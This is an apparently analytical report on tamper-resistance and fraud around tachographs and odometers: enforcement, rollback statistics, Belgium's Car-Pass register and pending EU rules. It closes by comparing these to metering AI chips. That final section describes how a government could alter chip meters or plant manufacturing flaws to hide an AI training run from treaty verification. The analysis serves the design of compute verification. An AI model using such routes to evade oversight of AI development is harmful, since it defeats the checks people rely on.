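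The deterrence calculation helps settle part of the disagreement. The chance of being caught is the number of checks multiplied by the chance that a check exposes the fraud, so doubling either has the same effect. More inspectors increase the number of checks. Technology can increase the chance of exposure, but only if it gives inspectors evidence they can see. The first digital tachograph gave them little, because it protected the signal in the cable but kept detailed speed data for only a day of driving. Anderson's judgement fits that device well, but it fits the smart tachograph less well because the newer device's position records and radio flags are meant for inspectors.

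More checks would also be fairly cheap. The Commission estimated that a check takes 45 minutes, so the roadside checks of 2021–2022 took about 1.3 million hours a year. That is the work of about 800 full-time officers, assuming one officer per check and excluding travel and paperwork. Even if the true number of officers were several times higher, doubling it would be a small expense for 27 countries.

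EU member states became less able to inspect digital tachographs while hauliers were buying trucks with better ones. Between 2019–2020 and 2021–2022, the number of officers trained to analyse digital tachographs fell from 20,058 to 17,081, and the number of devices for analysing them fell from 13,031 to 8,336. The European Commission called this "a continuous trend of decreasing enforcement capacity". Romania reported 366 trained officers and no devices.

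The 2021–2022 statistics can't show whether the smart tachograph made up for this, because many officers probably counted smart tachographs as ordinary digital ones. Officers recorded a smart device in only 2% of the vehicles they checked, although about a sixth of trucks should have had one by then through normal replacement since 2019. Several countries, including Spain and Denmark, reported no smart devices.

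## Why is an odometer easy to roll back, and how common is it?

An odometer is far simpler than a tachograph. A truck driver who falsifies his hours also risks being checked by an officer at the roadside or an auditor at his company, while a person selling a used car usually deals only with the buyer. The seller can ask a higher price if the odometer shows a lower distance.

### One number in the owner's hands

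In older cars, the odometer was a row of numbered wheels that turned with the gearbox. To roll it back, a fraudster had to tamper with the mechanism, which often left signs. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Consumer Advisory* still tells buyers to walk away if the digits are crooked, have gaps or jiggle when someone bangs on the dashboard.

In a modern car, a computer calculates distance from a sensor's signals and adds it to a total in electronic memory. The dashboard only displays that total, and anyone who can write to the memory can replace it. *Odometer tampering* (Pastori and Vergnani, 2017), a study for the European Parliament, reported that experts thought rollback had become easier since odometers went digital. It took a few minutes, and the equipment was openly sold from about €150. Carmakers protected other components better but had not locked the odometer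 against outside access.

A rolled-back odometer reading looks just like a genuine one. According to Pastori and Vergnani, even expert technicians with test equipment found a rollback very difficult to detect or prove. Heflich (2018), who assessed the problem for the Parliament's research service, also described the fraud as hard to track and leaving no trace. Some cars store the mileage in more than one computer, but this helps only if the fraudster missed a copy and someone compares the readings.

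An odometer stores only the total distance, so one change the day before a sale can erase several years of recorded use, and no signature or log shows who made it. A truck driver who wants to hide his driving from a tachograph has to interfere with the signal during each journey he wants to hide, because the device keeps many linked entries.

NHTSA's *The Incidence Rate of Odometer Fraud* (2002) describes a one-year-old Buick from a rental fleet that had 42,085 miles on its odometer at an auction in May 1996. Less than a month later, its new owner registered it in New Mexico with 12,086 miles. A clerical error or a broken odometer could explain the drop, but the agency considered a rollback the most likely cause.

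### A buyer instead of an inspector

In the typical American rollback, according to NHTSA, a trader buys a two- or three-year-old fleet car with high mileage at an auction, lowers the reading to something normal for its age, cleans the interior and sells the car to an unsuspecting dealer. The false reading raised the price by an average of $2,336. Equipment that costs a few hundred euros can therefore pay for itself with the first car.

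The eventual owner of a rolled-back car pays too much and then faces unexpected repairs. He may also replace safety-related parts too late, because he plans maintenance by the false reading. By the time anything breaks, the seller may be hard to find. An American owner who discovers the fraud must tell the next buyer that the reading is wrong, so he bears the loss himself unless he hides the fraud and passes the loss on.

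The buyer has to check the mileage, usually without training or earlier odometer readings. In a European Commission survey that Pastori and Vergnani cite, about 34% of used-car buyers had received no information about mileage checks or didn't know whether they had. When dealers did offer reassurance, they showed the service book in 33% of cases, gave only their word in 18%, and invited the customer to look at the odometer in 12%. Worn pedals or tyres provide some independent evidence of mileage, but a trader can replace both.

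Buyers' suspicion doesn't remove the incentive to cheat either. Suppose a car is worth €10,000 at its true mileage, a rollback adds €3,000 to the price, and buyers who have heard of the fraud offer €1,000 less for every car to cover unexpected repairs. An honest seller gets €9,000 and a cheat gets €12,000. Cheating still brings in €3,000 more, and the honest seller loses €1,000 because of other people's fraud.

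### Where the European figures come from

European institutions usually quote estimates that odometer fraud affects 5–12% of used cars sold within a country and 30–50% of those sold across a border, and that it causes €5.6–9.6 billion in damage a year. The European Parliament's *Odometer manipulation in motor vehicles* (2018), a resolution calling for new laws, attributes these figures to "studies". Pastori and Vergnani trace all three to a single 2010 report by the firm CRM automotive retail for Car-Pass, which records odometer readings in Belgium.

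That report used data from Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Its 5% and 12% figures were low and high scenarios, not the bounds of a measured rate. It estimated the damage in those countries at €1.4–2.8 billion, from inflated prices and extra repairs, and extrapolated this to the whole EU. Car-Pass had an interest in showing that the problem was large. The figures are also old, and repetition by official bodies has made them look better supported than they are.

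The estimates have also changed as they have been repeated. CITA's *EU Parliament calls on Commission to tackle odometer manipulation*, a joint statement by the vehicle inspectors' association, Car-Pass and five other organisations, cites a 2017 Parliament study as finding that odometer fraud affects "up to 40%" of cross-border sales and causes a loss of €8.9 billion a year, excluding cars sold within one country. That loss is close to the top of the 2010 range for the whole EU, although it leaves out most used-car sales.

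National estimates, which Pastori and Vergnani also collected, vary more than the cars probably do:

| Country | Share of used cars | Who produced the figure |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5–12.5% with a mileage discrepancy (2010) | The government's economic regulator |
| France | 11.3%, or 600,000 of 5.3 million sales (2013) | A motorists' association |
| Poland | 15% | Research published in 2017 |
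| Germany | About a third (2011) | Munich police and the inspection company TÜV Süd |
| Czech Republic | 37% of 220,000 sales (2014) | A member of the European Parliament |
| Italy | 50% | An investigative book |

The British figure counts discrepancies, some of which are honest mistakes. The German estimate included a loss of about €6 billion a year, which is more than the low estimate for the entire EU, so at least one of the two is badly wrong. Most of the experts Pastori and Vergnani interviewed thought the statistics understated the problem, but nobody had taken a random sample of European cars and established their true mileage. The estimates are good enough to show that rollback was common in many countries, but not to rank the countries.

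### Why imported cars are worse

A rollback is easiest to expose if someone recorded a higher reading earlier. An inspection station or garage in the same country may have such a record. When these estimates were made, earlier readings were rarely available after a car moved abroad, because most member states did not exchange them.

Suppose a German car has travelled 180,000 km. A trader turns the odometer back to 90,000 km and sells the car in Romania, where the authorities have no record of it. They enter 90,000 km as its first reading, and every later reading is consistent with that. In 2018 the European Parliament's transport committee described this as a risk of "legalising" a false reading. Fraudsters who can choose where to sell will probably pick countries that don't have the old readings, so rolled-back cars will be over-represented among exports.

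Odometer fraud affects some countries far more than others. In the Commission's 2014 survey, 1.7% of used-car buyers in the 15 older member states had bought their car abroad. The share was 12.6% in the 13 newer ones and 30% in Romania. If the midpoints of the 2010 ranges applied in Romania (8.5% for domestic cars and 40% for imports), about 18% of buyers there would have a car with a false reading. Between 15% and 20% of respondents in Bulgaria, Romania and Poland reported odometer tampering. This only weakly supports the 2010 ranges, because buyers can report only the fraud they notice, so the true rate in these countries was presumably higher.

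Odometer tampering also happens outside Europe. Estimates of tampering among used cars that New Zealand imports from Japan run from 10% to 70%, so they show little beyond the fact that the problem exists.

### How the American agency made its estimate

The origin of the US figure of about 450,000 rollbacks a year is much better documented. In 2001 NHTSA took a random sample of 10,000 registered cars, vans, pickups and sport utility vehicles up to 11 years old and looked them up in the database of Carfax, which sells vehicle histories. The histories combine odometer readings from ownership documents, auctions and, in some states, emissions tests.

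Carfax flagged 165 vehicles whose odometer reading had fallen between two dates. Four people at the agency examined each case and rejected 97. Some of the rejected vehicles had five-digit odometers, which start again from zero at 100,000 miles. In other cases, a clerk had probably left out a digit, as with a truck that apparently went from 284,334 miles to 28,560 in two weeks. Of the remaining 68 cases, 37 were likely frauds and 31 were possible ones.

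The agency then estimated how many rollbacks the database missed by looking up 6,846 vehicles whose rollbacks its investigators had already proven. Carfax had histories for 6,692 of them but had flagged only 2,780, or about 42%. It missed the others because nobody had recorded the true mileage before the rollback, someone had altered the ownership document to match, or the false mileage was still above the last recorded one. Correcting for such cases raised the figure from 68 to about 171.

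Many vehicles in the sample were too young to have reached the age when rollback is most common, and the database was incomplete before 1992. After adjusting for both, NHTSA estimated a 3.47% chance (range 2.68% to 4.26%) that a vehicle's odometer would be rolled back in its first 11 years. Across all registered vehicles, that is 452,000 cases a year. Buyers overpaid by $2,336 per case, or about $1.06 billion a year.

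More than half of the estimate comes from the correction for missed cases, and the proven cases that the correction relies on were mainly fleet cars that investigators had caught. If fraud is easier to prove when it leaves a paper trail, the database misses an even larger share of the fraud that leaves none, and the estimate is too low. Counting all 31 possible cases as fraud biases the estimate upward. The American percentage also can't be compared directly with Europe's 5–12%, which is a share of cars sold, because it is a risk over 11 years and some vehicles are never resold in that time.

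No newer official count seems to have replaced the 2002 estimate, which an NHTSA brochure for car buyers still cites. NHTSA's archived web page *Odometer Fraud* reported "a definite escalation in fraud" between 2002 and 2005, but this was the impression of the agency's investigators, not a new estimate.

In 2013, Carfax reported about 190,000 rollbacks a year. It sells a product that buyers use to detect rollbacks, so its number needs independent confirmation. If Carfax counted only the rollbacks visible in its own files, and those were still 42% of the total, the true number would be about 450,000. The lower figure is therefore not evidence that the fraud has declined.

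### Disclosure law in the United States

Congress banned odometer tampering in 1972, and from 1973 sellers had to state the mileage in writing. The Truth in Mileage Act of 1986 moved this statement onto the title, the document that proves ownership. States must protect titles against forgery. A seller who knows that the reading is wrong must say so. Auction companies must keep records for at least four years and dealers for five, so that investigators can follow a car from one owner to the next. In 2002, the rules covered vehicles less than ten years old.

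The best evidence that this helped comes from two studies of cars from the same leasing company, tracked through the same 23 states. In 1985 the Illinois attorney general's office compared the mileage at which the company had sold its cars with the mileage on their later titles. It found that 49.8% of the cars with later readings had been rolled back. Pennsylvania repeated the comparison in 1992 and found that 3.91% had been. The Pennsylvania report attributed the drop to the 1986 law and more criminal prosecutions.

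The fall is hard to dismiss because it is so large, and forged titles can't easily explain it because the starting figure came from the leasing company. But most states didn't begin issuing the new titles until 1990 or 1991, and the last complied in 1994, so prosecutions may have caused much of the fall. NHTSA said it had no data to measure the law's effect. When it surveyed the states in 1997, only seven had information suggesting that the disclosure rules deterred fraud.

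The chance of punishment was small. The agency had four field investigators for the whole country, and its cases led to 138 convictions in 11 years. At 452,000 rollbacks a year, that is about one conviction for every 36,000 rollbacks. The states prosecute some cases too, and a professional who rolls back hundreds of cars runs a much higher risk than that average, but someone who alters a single car before selling it runs little risk.

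One of NHTSA's cheaper measures was to write to victims and tell them how to recover their losses, usually from the dealer who had sold them the car. According to the agency, dealers who had to pay became more careful about which wholesalers they bought from. This gave dealers, who had experience of the trade, a financial reason to check the odometer reading before the car reached a private buyer.

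### Europe's duty on manufacturers

Since September 2017, an EU regulation has required carmakers to "effectively deter reprogramming of the odometer readings" in new vehicle types, including any copies of the readings stored in engine or transmission computers. The authority that approves the vehicle for sale must also approve the protection. The requirement does not cover older models, which make up much of the used market for years.

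The regulation includes no method for testing whether the protection works. In 2018 the European Parliament asked for a test method or for certification under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. The international motoring federation FIA had proposed this at the United Nations in 2015. FIA Region I's *The European Parliament sets out to end mileage fraud* repeats the demand for performance checks.

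Manufacturers objected that certification was not worth its cost. Their European association and the supplier Continental added that if every car had the same protection, one successful attack would work on all of them. That is a fair warning against a uniform design, but Pastori and Vergnani note that the proposal set common requirements and let each manufacturer choose how to meet them. Continental's own tachographs have to be certified. Certification did not stop people from using magnets to tamper with the sensors, but it did require someone outside the company to test the device.

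The same regulation requires manufacturers to give independent garages access to a car's diagnostic system, so manufacturers can't protect the odometer by blocking all outside access. They have to let mechanics read faults but not change the mileage. The tachograph makes this distinction with different types of card.

The duty's effect is unknown. When the Parliament asked the Commission in May 2018 to monitor the duty, hardly any cars built to the new rule could have reached the used market.

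### Bans that few can enforce

By 2018, odometer manipulation was illegal in 26 of the EU's 28 member states, but only six treated it as a criminal offence. The European Parliament's transport committee noted that people could freely buy the equipment and software, and wanted member states to make it a crime to supply them for fraud. The full Parliament asked for penalties for both the owner who orders a rollback and the person who carries it out.

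Only ten countries had additional measures that let buyers verify a car's mileage. Elsewhere, victims often would not know that anyone had broken the law. Nearly all the countries covered by the high estimates had banned rollback, so a ban was not enough, though nobody knows how common rollback would have been without one.

Under a provisional deal that EU negotiators reached on 2 December 2026, people buying a used car could also request its odometer history, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter controls on odometer fraud and modern car systems inspections*. Infobae's *Adiós a las fronteras para la ITV* (2026) adds that, before the sale, buyers would have to be told they have this right. The Parliament and the Council still have to adopt the deal formally, and member states would then have three years to put it into national law.

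## Do registers of past readings stop odometer fraud?

A reading register is a database of a vehicle's past odometer readings that the vehicle's owner does not control. It does not change the odometer itself, but someone who rewrites the total in a car's memory can't alter the reading that a garage reported last year, so a buyer can compare the dashboard with the register. Belgium and the Netherlands have such registers, and the European Union has been trying since 2018 to extend them to all its member states.

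### Who reports to Car-Pass

Belgium's parliament passed the law behind its register on 11 June 2004, and the register has run since the end of 2006. Associations of the car industry and of motorists founded Car-Pass, the non-profit body that keeps the database. Its income comes from selling the documents at a price the government sets.

According to Car-Pass' *Annual Report 2023*, garages, body shops, tyre companies and inspection stations must report the odometer reading each time they work on or inspect a car or light van. Since January 2020, manufacturers have also had to report four times a year on connected cars, which send them data while in use. The database received 19.38 million readings in 2023 and, according to the *Annual Report* for 2025, 22.98 million in 2025.

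| Source of the readings | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Garages and other repairers | 9.26 million | 10.00 million |
| Inspection stations | 6.24 million | 6.50 million |
| Connected cars | 2.78 million | 5.16 million |
| Foreign records of imported cars | 0.64 million | 0.80 million |
| Lookups of a car's history | 0.47 million | 0.52 million |

Anyone who sells a used car in Belgium, including a private owner, must give the buyer a Car-Pass, a document no more than two months old that lists the car's dated odometer readings. If the seller doesn't, the buyer can cancel the sale and get a full refund. The buyer only has to prove that he never received the document, not that there was fraud, which is very difficult to prove on a modern car.

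Most of the people who report readings, such as mechanics who change the oil, have no stake in the car's sale. A seller also can't easily influence all of them, because 14,597 companies reported in 2025. Their mistakes are a bigger worry, because if a mechanic types 180,000 instead of 108,000, the next correct reading makes an honest owner look like a cheat. Errors in identifying the car have become much rarer since July 2023, when garages gained the option of entering its number plate instead of its long identification number. Among garages that used the plate, the database rejected 0.18% of readings because it did not recognise the vehicle, compared with 4.10% before.

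The register also depends on buyers looking at it. In a survey for Car-Pass, 65% of 552 recent used-car buyers said they had consulted the document before buying. Many online advertisements still lack the link to the car's history that Belgian law requires.

The Dutch register belongs to RDW, the national vehicle authority. A study for the Belgian government, which Car-Pass cites, found that the Netherlands was the only other EU country with a system comparable to Belgium's. Car-Pass' *A study for the European Parliament calls for concerted action* reports that Pastori and Vergnani recommended both systems as models for other countries. The two registers exchange readings, which matters most for cars that cross the border.

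### The most a rollback can hide

Suppose an inspector records a car's odometer reading of 80,000 km in the register, and the owner drives the car to 110,000 km before he sells it. If he resets the odometer to 85,000 km, the register won't expose him, because the car could plausibly have travelled only 5,000 km since the inspection. The register would expose a reset to 60,000 km, because that is below the recorded reading.

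Let r be the last recorded reading, T the true distance at the time of sale and D the distance on the dashboard. The register exposes a rollback only if D is less than r, so an undetected rollback can hide at most T − r, the distance the car has travelled since its last reading. In the example that is 30,000 km. The same limit applies to any running total that someone reads at intervals, including a chip's count at departure and arrival.

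The limit holds only if the last reading was true. An owner who drives 30,000 km a year could reset the odometer before every annual inspection so that it shows an increase of only 10,000. After six years the car has travelled 180,000 km, but the register shows a steady rise to 60,000. The owner would have to start when the car is new and reset the odometer before every visit to a garage.

A trader who buys a car at auction and sells it a month later can't do that, because he can't change what garages reported before he owned it. Car-Pass says people generally roll the odometer back just before a sale, so the register blocks the usual fraud. Long-term fraud takes about as much persistence as falsifying a tachograph.

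A register also doesn't help if the odometer undercounts. Every reading copies the odometer's total, so a device that blocked the distance signal would produce a consistent series of false readings. Connected cars presumably send the same total that the dashboard shows, so their readings are more frequent but not independent.

A buyer can still look for an implausible pattern. If the car in the first example was four years old at its inspection and is now six, its yearly distance seems to have fallen from 20,000 km to 2,500 km. This is only a hint of fraud, because cars travel less as they age. According to Car-Pass, Belgian cars and vans average 20,225 km in their first year and 12,074 km when they are ten years old.

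More frequent readings reduce the distance a single rollback can hide. The table shows the maximum for a car driven the Belgian average of 14,172 km a year and for a heavily used car.

| Time since the last reading | Average car | Car driven 40,000 km a year |
|---|---|---|
| Four years | 56,700 km | 160,000 km |
| Two years | 28,300 km | 80,000 km |
| One year | 14,200 km | 40,000 km |
| Six months | 7,100 km | 20,000 km |
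| Three months | 3,500 km | 10,000 km |

The first two rows describe a register that relies on inspections alone. The Council of the EU's *Preparation of the Council meeting* (2025) notes that most member states first inspect a car four years after registration, and many inspect it only every two years after that. A leased car can cover a very high mileage before its first inspection, so the cars that are most profitable to roll back also have the longest gaps between readings.

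Belgium does better because garages report too. At the end of 2023, a car in active use had an average of 19.6 readings at an average age of 9.2 years, or about two a year. Connected cars come close to the last row. In 2025 the register received 5.16 million readings from 1.61 million of them, about 3.2 each instead of four. Not all manufacturers report as often as they should, and the Belgian economic inspectorate had to send reminders to some that were slow to start. Connected cars made up only about a fifth of the cars and vans in active use, so garages and inspection stations are still the main check on the rest.

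### Did fraud fall in Belgium?

Car-Pass, which operates the system, says it cut new cases of odometer fraud from over 60,000 a year to 1,466 in 2025. Both figures are Car-Pass's own, and they measure different things. The first must be an estimate of all rollbacks, because no register existed then to count them. The second is the number of cars whose reading at sale was lower than an earlier reading.

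The count leaves out every rollback that left the odometer above the last recorded reading and most rollbacks of imported cars without a foreign record. It may also include some honest errors, since Car-Pass calls the cases "(highly) probable" fraud. NHTSA rejected more than half of the apparent rollbacks in its American sample.

These problems are probably too small to explain the whole fall. The 1,466 cases were 0.17% of the 855,169 documents that Car-Pass issued in 2025. If 60,000 rollbacks still happened each year, the register would have to miss about 98% of them. The American database missed 58% of the rollbacks that investigators had proven. If Car-Pass missed the same share, Belgium would have about 3,500 cases a year, or 0.4% of sales. Even ten times the recorded count would be 1.7% of sales, while 60,000 cases would be 7%. The rollbacks that the register misses on Belgian cars are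 also likely to be small, because of the limit on what a single rollback can hide.

The starting figure of 7% is less well supported. It fits the usual European range of 5–12%, but that range also comes from a report for Car-Pass.

The only recent Belgian figure that doesn't come from the operator comes from carVertical, a vehicle-history company that also has a commercial interest. The Brussels Times' *Belgium keeps 8th spot in Europe's used car market transparency index*, a promoted article, gives a rate of 2.1% among the cars that carVertical checked, twelve times the Car-Pass rate. carVertical's *EU Market Transparency Index 2025* (2025) explains that the sample consists of reports that its customers bought between September 2024 and August 2025. People are more likely to pay for a report on a car that worries them, and the company benefits if fraud seems common. The figure is therefore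 probably too high for the whole market, while the Car-Pass figure is too low.

The fall also seems to have happened early. The Brussels Times' *Speedometer fraud almost entirely vanishes in Belgium* reports Car-Pass counts of 1,239 cases in 2014 and 1,197 in 2015. The count was 1,640 in 2023 and, according to The Brussels Times' *Car-Pass posts another record year* (2025), 1,411 in 2024. More readings from abroad since 2020 may have exposed cases the register would once have missed, so fraud could have fallen further even with a steady count.

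The remaining cases involve large drops, averaging 79,379 km in 2025. The biggest drop in 2023 was on a 2012 Mercedes that went from 818,154 km to 257,881. A register is more likely to find large drops, because a small one can leave the odometer above its last recorded reading. Some of these sellers may not have known about the register, or may have hoped that the buyer wouldn't check it.

Belgium's criminal ban on odometer manipulation may also have helped, but bans elsewhere did not stop the fraud, so the register is the more likely cause of the fall. Measuring how much of the fall the register caused would require a comparison with a similar country over the same years.

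### A clean history at the border

A trader who takes a car to a country without its earlier readings can roll the odometer back to any figure without contradicting a record. The same is true just before a country starts a register. The first entry for each car is whatever the odometer shows that day, so a car rolled back the week before gets a clean history.

Imported cars accounted for 12.7% of the documents that Car-Pass issued in 2025 but 37% of the fraud cases. The fraud rate was 0.50% for imports and 0.12% for domestic sales. The true difference is probably larger, because Car-Pass can check an import only if it can get foreign readings for the car from RDW or from manufacturers' central databases. Car-Pass' *1578 cases of odometer fraud were uncovered in 2021* puts the share of imports with such readings at 48.5%. The share was 53% in 2023 and still only "more than half" in 2025. If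 all 543 import cases in 2025 came from cars with foreign readings, the fraud rate among those cars was close to 1%. The rate may well be higher among the other imports, since a careful fraudster would choose a car with no record.

Belgium's exchange of readings with the Netherlands is the nearest thing to a test of whether sharing them works. Chini, in *More fraud with secondhand cars in Belgium*, reported before 2020 that cars from the Netherlands made up 38% of all the cases Car-Pass had detected, and that the exchange had exposed them. Fraud on Dutch cars then fell by 58% in two years, according to Car-Pass. Traders may have switched to cars from other countries. From 2020, however, manufacturers had to supply the foreign readings they held for cars of any origin, and the rate of detected fraud among all imports fell from 2.4% that year to 0.58% in 2023. The share of imports with a foreign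 history rose slightly between 2021 and 2023, which should have exposed more fraud, so fraud probably did fall.

Exchanging readings between countries can put imported cars under the same limit as domestic ones, but not a stricter one. Suppose a Dutch garage reports 150,000 km, the owner drives another 20,000 km and a Belgian trader buys the car. Without the exchange, the trader could show 70,000 km. With it, he has to show at least 150,000 km, so he can hide at most 20,000 km.

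In 2023 Belgium also supplied 371,388 of its own readings, covering 32,098 vehicles, to the Netherlands, Slovakia and Latvia. Buyers in other countries are less likely to see a Belgian car's history, so some of the fraud that disappeared from Belgium may have moved to those countries. The 2015 claim that odometer fraud had almost vanished excluded the import and export trade.

### The European Union's response

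In April 2018 the European Parliament's transport committee asked for national registers that authorities could read across borders. ERTICO, a European association for transport technology, reported that the committee suggested exchanging the readings through EUCARIS, a system that national authorities already use for vehicle and driving-licence data. The full Parliament adopted the committee's resolution the following month but could not make law on its own. The European Commission presented a proposal seven years later, on 24 April 2025.

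EU law already required inspection stations to record odometer readings. The Commission also wanted professionals to report readings at every repair or service, and manufacturers to report readings from connected cars every three months. It proposed annual inspections for cars and vans over ten years old. Car-Pass saw its own system as the model for the proposal.

The Council of the EU, which represents member states, then limited the duty on garages to manufacturer-authorised workshops and let each country decide whether to include independent ones. A minority of governments opposed the odometer rules altogether because of the administrative burden and doubts about the legal basis. Parliament included independent garages, but according to EU Reporter they would have to report only if a repair took more than an hour, to spare small businesses extra work.

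| | Commission, April 2025 | Council, December 2025 | Parliament, May 2026 | Provisional deal, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garages | All, at every repair or service | Only those that manufacturers authorise | All, if the repair takes over an hour | States must create more opportunities to report |
| Connected cars | Every three months | Every three months | Manufacturers must report | At regular intervals |
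| Annual inspection after ten years | Yes | No | No | No |

The provisional deal is therefore strongest for new connected cars and weakest for older ones. If a ten-year-old car travels 12,000 km a year and its odometer is read only at inspections every two years, a seller can hide up to 24,000 km. Annual inspections would have halved that. Car-Pass found in 2023 that popular models 10 to 15 years old, such as the Volkswagen Golf, were frequent targets. The European Transport Safety Council's *EU drops annual checks for older cars in vehicle inspection deal* (2026) criticises the package as the "bare minimum" for road safety, though the council is concerned with crashes rather than car prices. The deal also keeps the first inspection at four years, though Pastori and Vergnani had wanted it earlier.

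Buyers will also have weaker rights than in Belgium, because they will have to request a car's history, which Belgian buyers get without asking. The Brussels Times reports that the process must be simple and must not cost too much.

The Commission wanted countries to exchange readings through its own system, MOVE-HUB, but many governments preferred to keep EUCARIS and worried that linking the two would lead to costs, errors and data breaches. The Council's text let them use EUCARIS as long as it connected to MOVE-HUB, and the Commission gave up the idea of a central European database. Under this arrangement, a buyer's protection depends on whether the country the car came from recorded readings and answers requests for them. The same problem arose with tachographs, when some national offices did not join TACHOnet or often failed to reply to requests.

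Governments can't vouch for data from connected cars either. Under the Council's text, member states are not responsible for its quality, because they have no direct access to it. newmobility.news' *Europe agrees to adopt Belgian Car-Pass system to combat odometer fraud* (2025) reports that the Council's version would require every country to make odometer manipulation a crime.

If Parliament and the Council formally adopt the deal early in 2027, member states' three years to write it into national law will end in early 2030, almost twelve years after Parliament's resolution.

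## What changes when the cheat is a state?

A dealer who rolls back odometers can buy the equipment for about €150, and the haulier in the deterrence calculation gained €5,000 a year by silencing a sensor. Neither would pay a laboratory to take a microchip apart. They buy a method that someone else developed for thousands of customers, and they have to hide it from the police. A government that wanted to hide an AI training run would have far more to gain and could use its own laboratories. It would also direct the police, technicians and inspectors, and control the site where the chips are kept.

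### What a government could do to a meter

Ansari divides the likely attackers of a chip's meter into three groups. Companies that want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties would mostly look for weaknesses in software, which existing techniques can deal with in principle. Well-funded groups outside government, working in countries that tolerate them, could also attack the hardware of selected chips with commercially available tools. Governments could also use specialised laboratories where experts open a chip and alter individual circuits.

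He doubts that a government would do this to thousands of chips, because each one needs separate expert work. He worries more about a hidden flaw that a government plants during design, manufacture or packaging, because every chip from that production run would carry it.

His doubt is more convincing for large diversions than for small ones. Sixteen H100s would exceed the draft treaty's lower threshold in about a week, and one laboratory could alter that many. If a team needed two days per chip, ten teams could alter a thousand in 200 days, and the alterations would last through every later journey. The two days are a guess, but a government that plans years ahead could take longer.

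The effort also depends on whether the secrets in one chip work for others. In 1998 Anderson estimated that the equipment for reading the secrets out of a smart card cost about 150,000 ECU (the unit that preceded the euro). Pay-TV pirates could recover that cost because every card held the same secrets, so opening one let them forge as many as they wanted. Attacks on mobile-phone cards, each of which holds only its own secrets, were not widespread. If every chip had its own keys, even a government would have to start again with each one.

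A government needs influence over a manufacturer to plant a flaw. Few governments have that influence today, because the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the production of the most advanced chips. But China is investing heavily in its own production, and a government whose companies made both the chip and its meter could plant a flaw in the meter, much as a haulier could if he built his own tachograph.

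### Protections that need an honest government

Most vehicle protections work because an official will act against the cheat. The table shows what happens to these protections if the official works for the cheat.

| Protection | Who makes it work for vehicles | If the government is the cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Seals and calibration | Workshops that the state approves and can strike off | Technicians follow orders, and the state keeps the register of seal marks |
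| Personal cards | A national card office | The office can issue extra identities |
| Roadside checks and audits | Police and inspectors | They look elsewhere |
| Toll records and camera images | Toll companies and police | The state can withhold or alter them |
| Register of odometer readings | Thousands of garages | The state can rewrite its own register, but not copies abroad |
| Fines and loss of licence | Courts | No ordinary court can make a state pay |

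The register is the only one of these that still partly works when the cheat is a state, because Belgium and the Netherlands hold some of each other's odometer readings. Whether a source is independent depends on who is cheating. A toll company is independent of a haulier but may not be independent of the government that licenses it.

A verifying state can also gather evidence without the other side's help. Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance* that satellite images and intelligence can show broadly how another country is investing in computing and electricity. They don't reliably show what the computers do, so an agreement about computations needs the cooperation of the country being checked. That country then has to give access to sites it may also use for military or intelligence work, and it may fear that this makes it less secure.

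A lone driver can use a magnet without telling anyone, but a government has the disadvantage of needing scientists, guards and managers, any of whom may talk. The Dutch magnet fraud became public because a driver refused to take part and his union went to the press. An engineer in a secret programme would take a much greater risk by speaking out.

### States inside the tachograph system

The tachograph already depends on governments. Each state signs the keys of its own cards, and vehicle units in every other state accept those cards. *Digital Tachograph System European Root Policy* (Bishop and Nordvik, 2009) sets out how the European Root Certification Authority (ERCA), which sits above the states in the system, checks them.

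A state must submit its own security policy before ERCA will certify its keys. ERCA certifies them only if its review of the policy gives it sufficient grounds to expect that the state will meet the common requirements. ERCA still carries out these reviews. *Approval NL Policy digital and smart tachographs* (ERCA, 2025) confirms that a new Dutch policy passed and that ERCA is therefore ready to serve the Dutch bodies.

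The checks after approval are weaker because the state audits itself. It runs the first audit within a year and then one every two years, or every year if the last audit found a fault, and sends ERCA the report. If reports are late, ERCA can stop certifying new keys. It must also revoke a state's certificates if it reasonably suspects that someone has compromised the state's secret key.

These rules mainly guard against theft and carelessness. A government could keep its key secure, as they require, and still use it to issue false cards. Because the cards would carry valid certificates, foreign inspectors could not tell them from legitimate ones. If another country's card office used TACHOnet to check whether a driver already had a card, the answer would come from the government that had issued the false one.

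The damage would at least stay within that state's cards, because each certificate shows who signed it, and ERCA could refuse to certify the state's next key. But a state may use a key for up to two years, and driver cards last up to five, so a state that lost its certification just after a renewal could leave working cards in circulation for almost seven years. Revocation is supposed to take effect sooner, but ERCA publishes it on a website, which a vehicle unit in an older truck can't check.

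The secret keys that pair the original digital tachographs with their motion sensors are the same across Europe. ERCA sends one half of the master key to states that produce workshop cards and the other half to states with vehicle unit manufacturers. A government that legitimately held the first half could buy a vehicle unit and would need only to extract the second half from it. Bishop and Nordvik put the confidentiality of these keys in their highest class, in which a breach leads to "a complete breakdown".

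No government has much reason to defeat tachographs itself, because it can help its hauliers by inspecting less. Anderson reported in 1998 that some governments ignored the EU's target of inspecting 1% of tachograph charts. The European Commission can take a member state that neglects its duties to the Court of Justice, which can impose fines. Other countries can also check the state's trucks when they cross the border. Foreign inspectors can't check a chip this way if it never leaves its owner's territory.

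### Countries outside the European Union

The AETR, a European agreement on the hours of international truck crews, has been in force since 1976 and extends rules similar to the EU's to non-EU countries, including Russia and Belarus. In 1998 Anderson pointed out that the plans for digital tachographs did not explain who would control the issuing of cards in such countries. He suggested considering sanctions for authorities that negligently issued duplicates.

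Eight years later, much of this was still unresolved. *Implementation of the AETR* (2006), a plan that EU-funded experts and an association of enforcement bodies wrote for UNECE, the United Nations body that looks after the agreement, lists the gaps. The EU's arrangements for approving security policies and issuing keys did not legally cover the non-EU countries in the agreement. Each country would decide how to discipline its workshops. Without a shared network, a driver could get cards from two countries.

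The AETR also gave no one the power to decide disputes. If one EU member state claimed that a tachograph approved by another was defective, the European Commission would decide the matter if the two could not agree within four months. Under the AETR, the countries only had to "endeavour to settle the dispute". Following an earlier request, the agreement had also left out the words that put the single testing laboratory under the Commission's authority.

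The EU did have one strong way to put pressure on countries, because a country without keys can't issue tachograph cards. The root policy sets out when the European Root Certification Authority (ERCA) may withhold keys or revoke certificates, but it doesn't name any state that ERCA has penalized in this way for issuing false cards or neglecting inspections.

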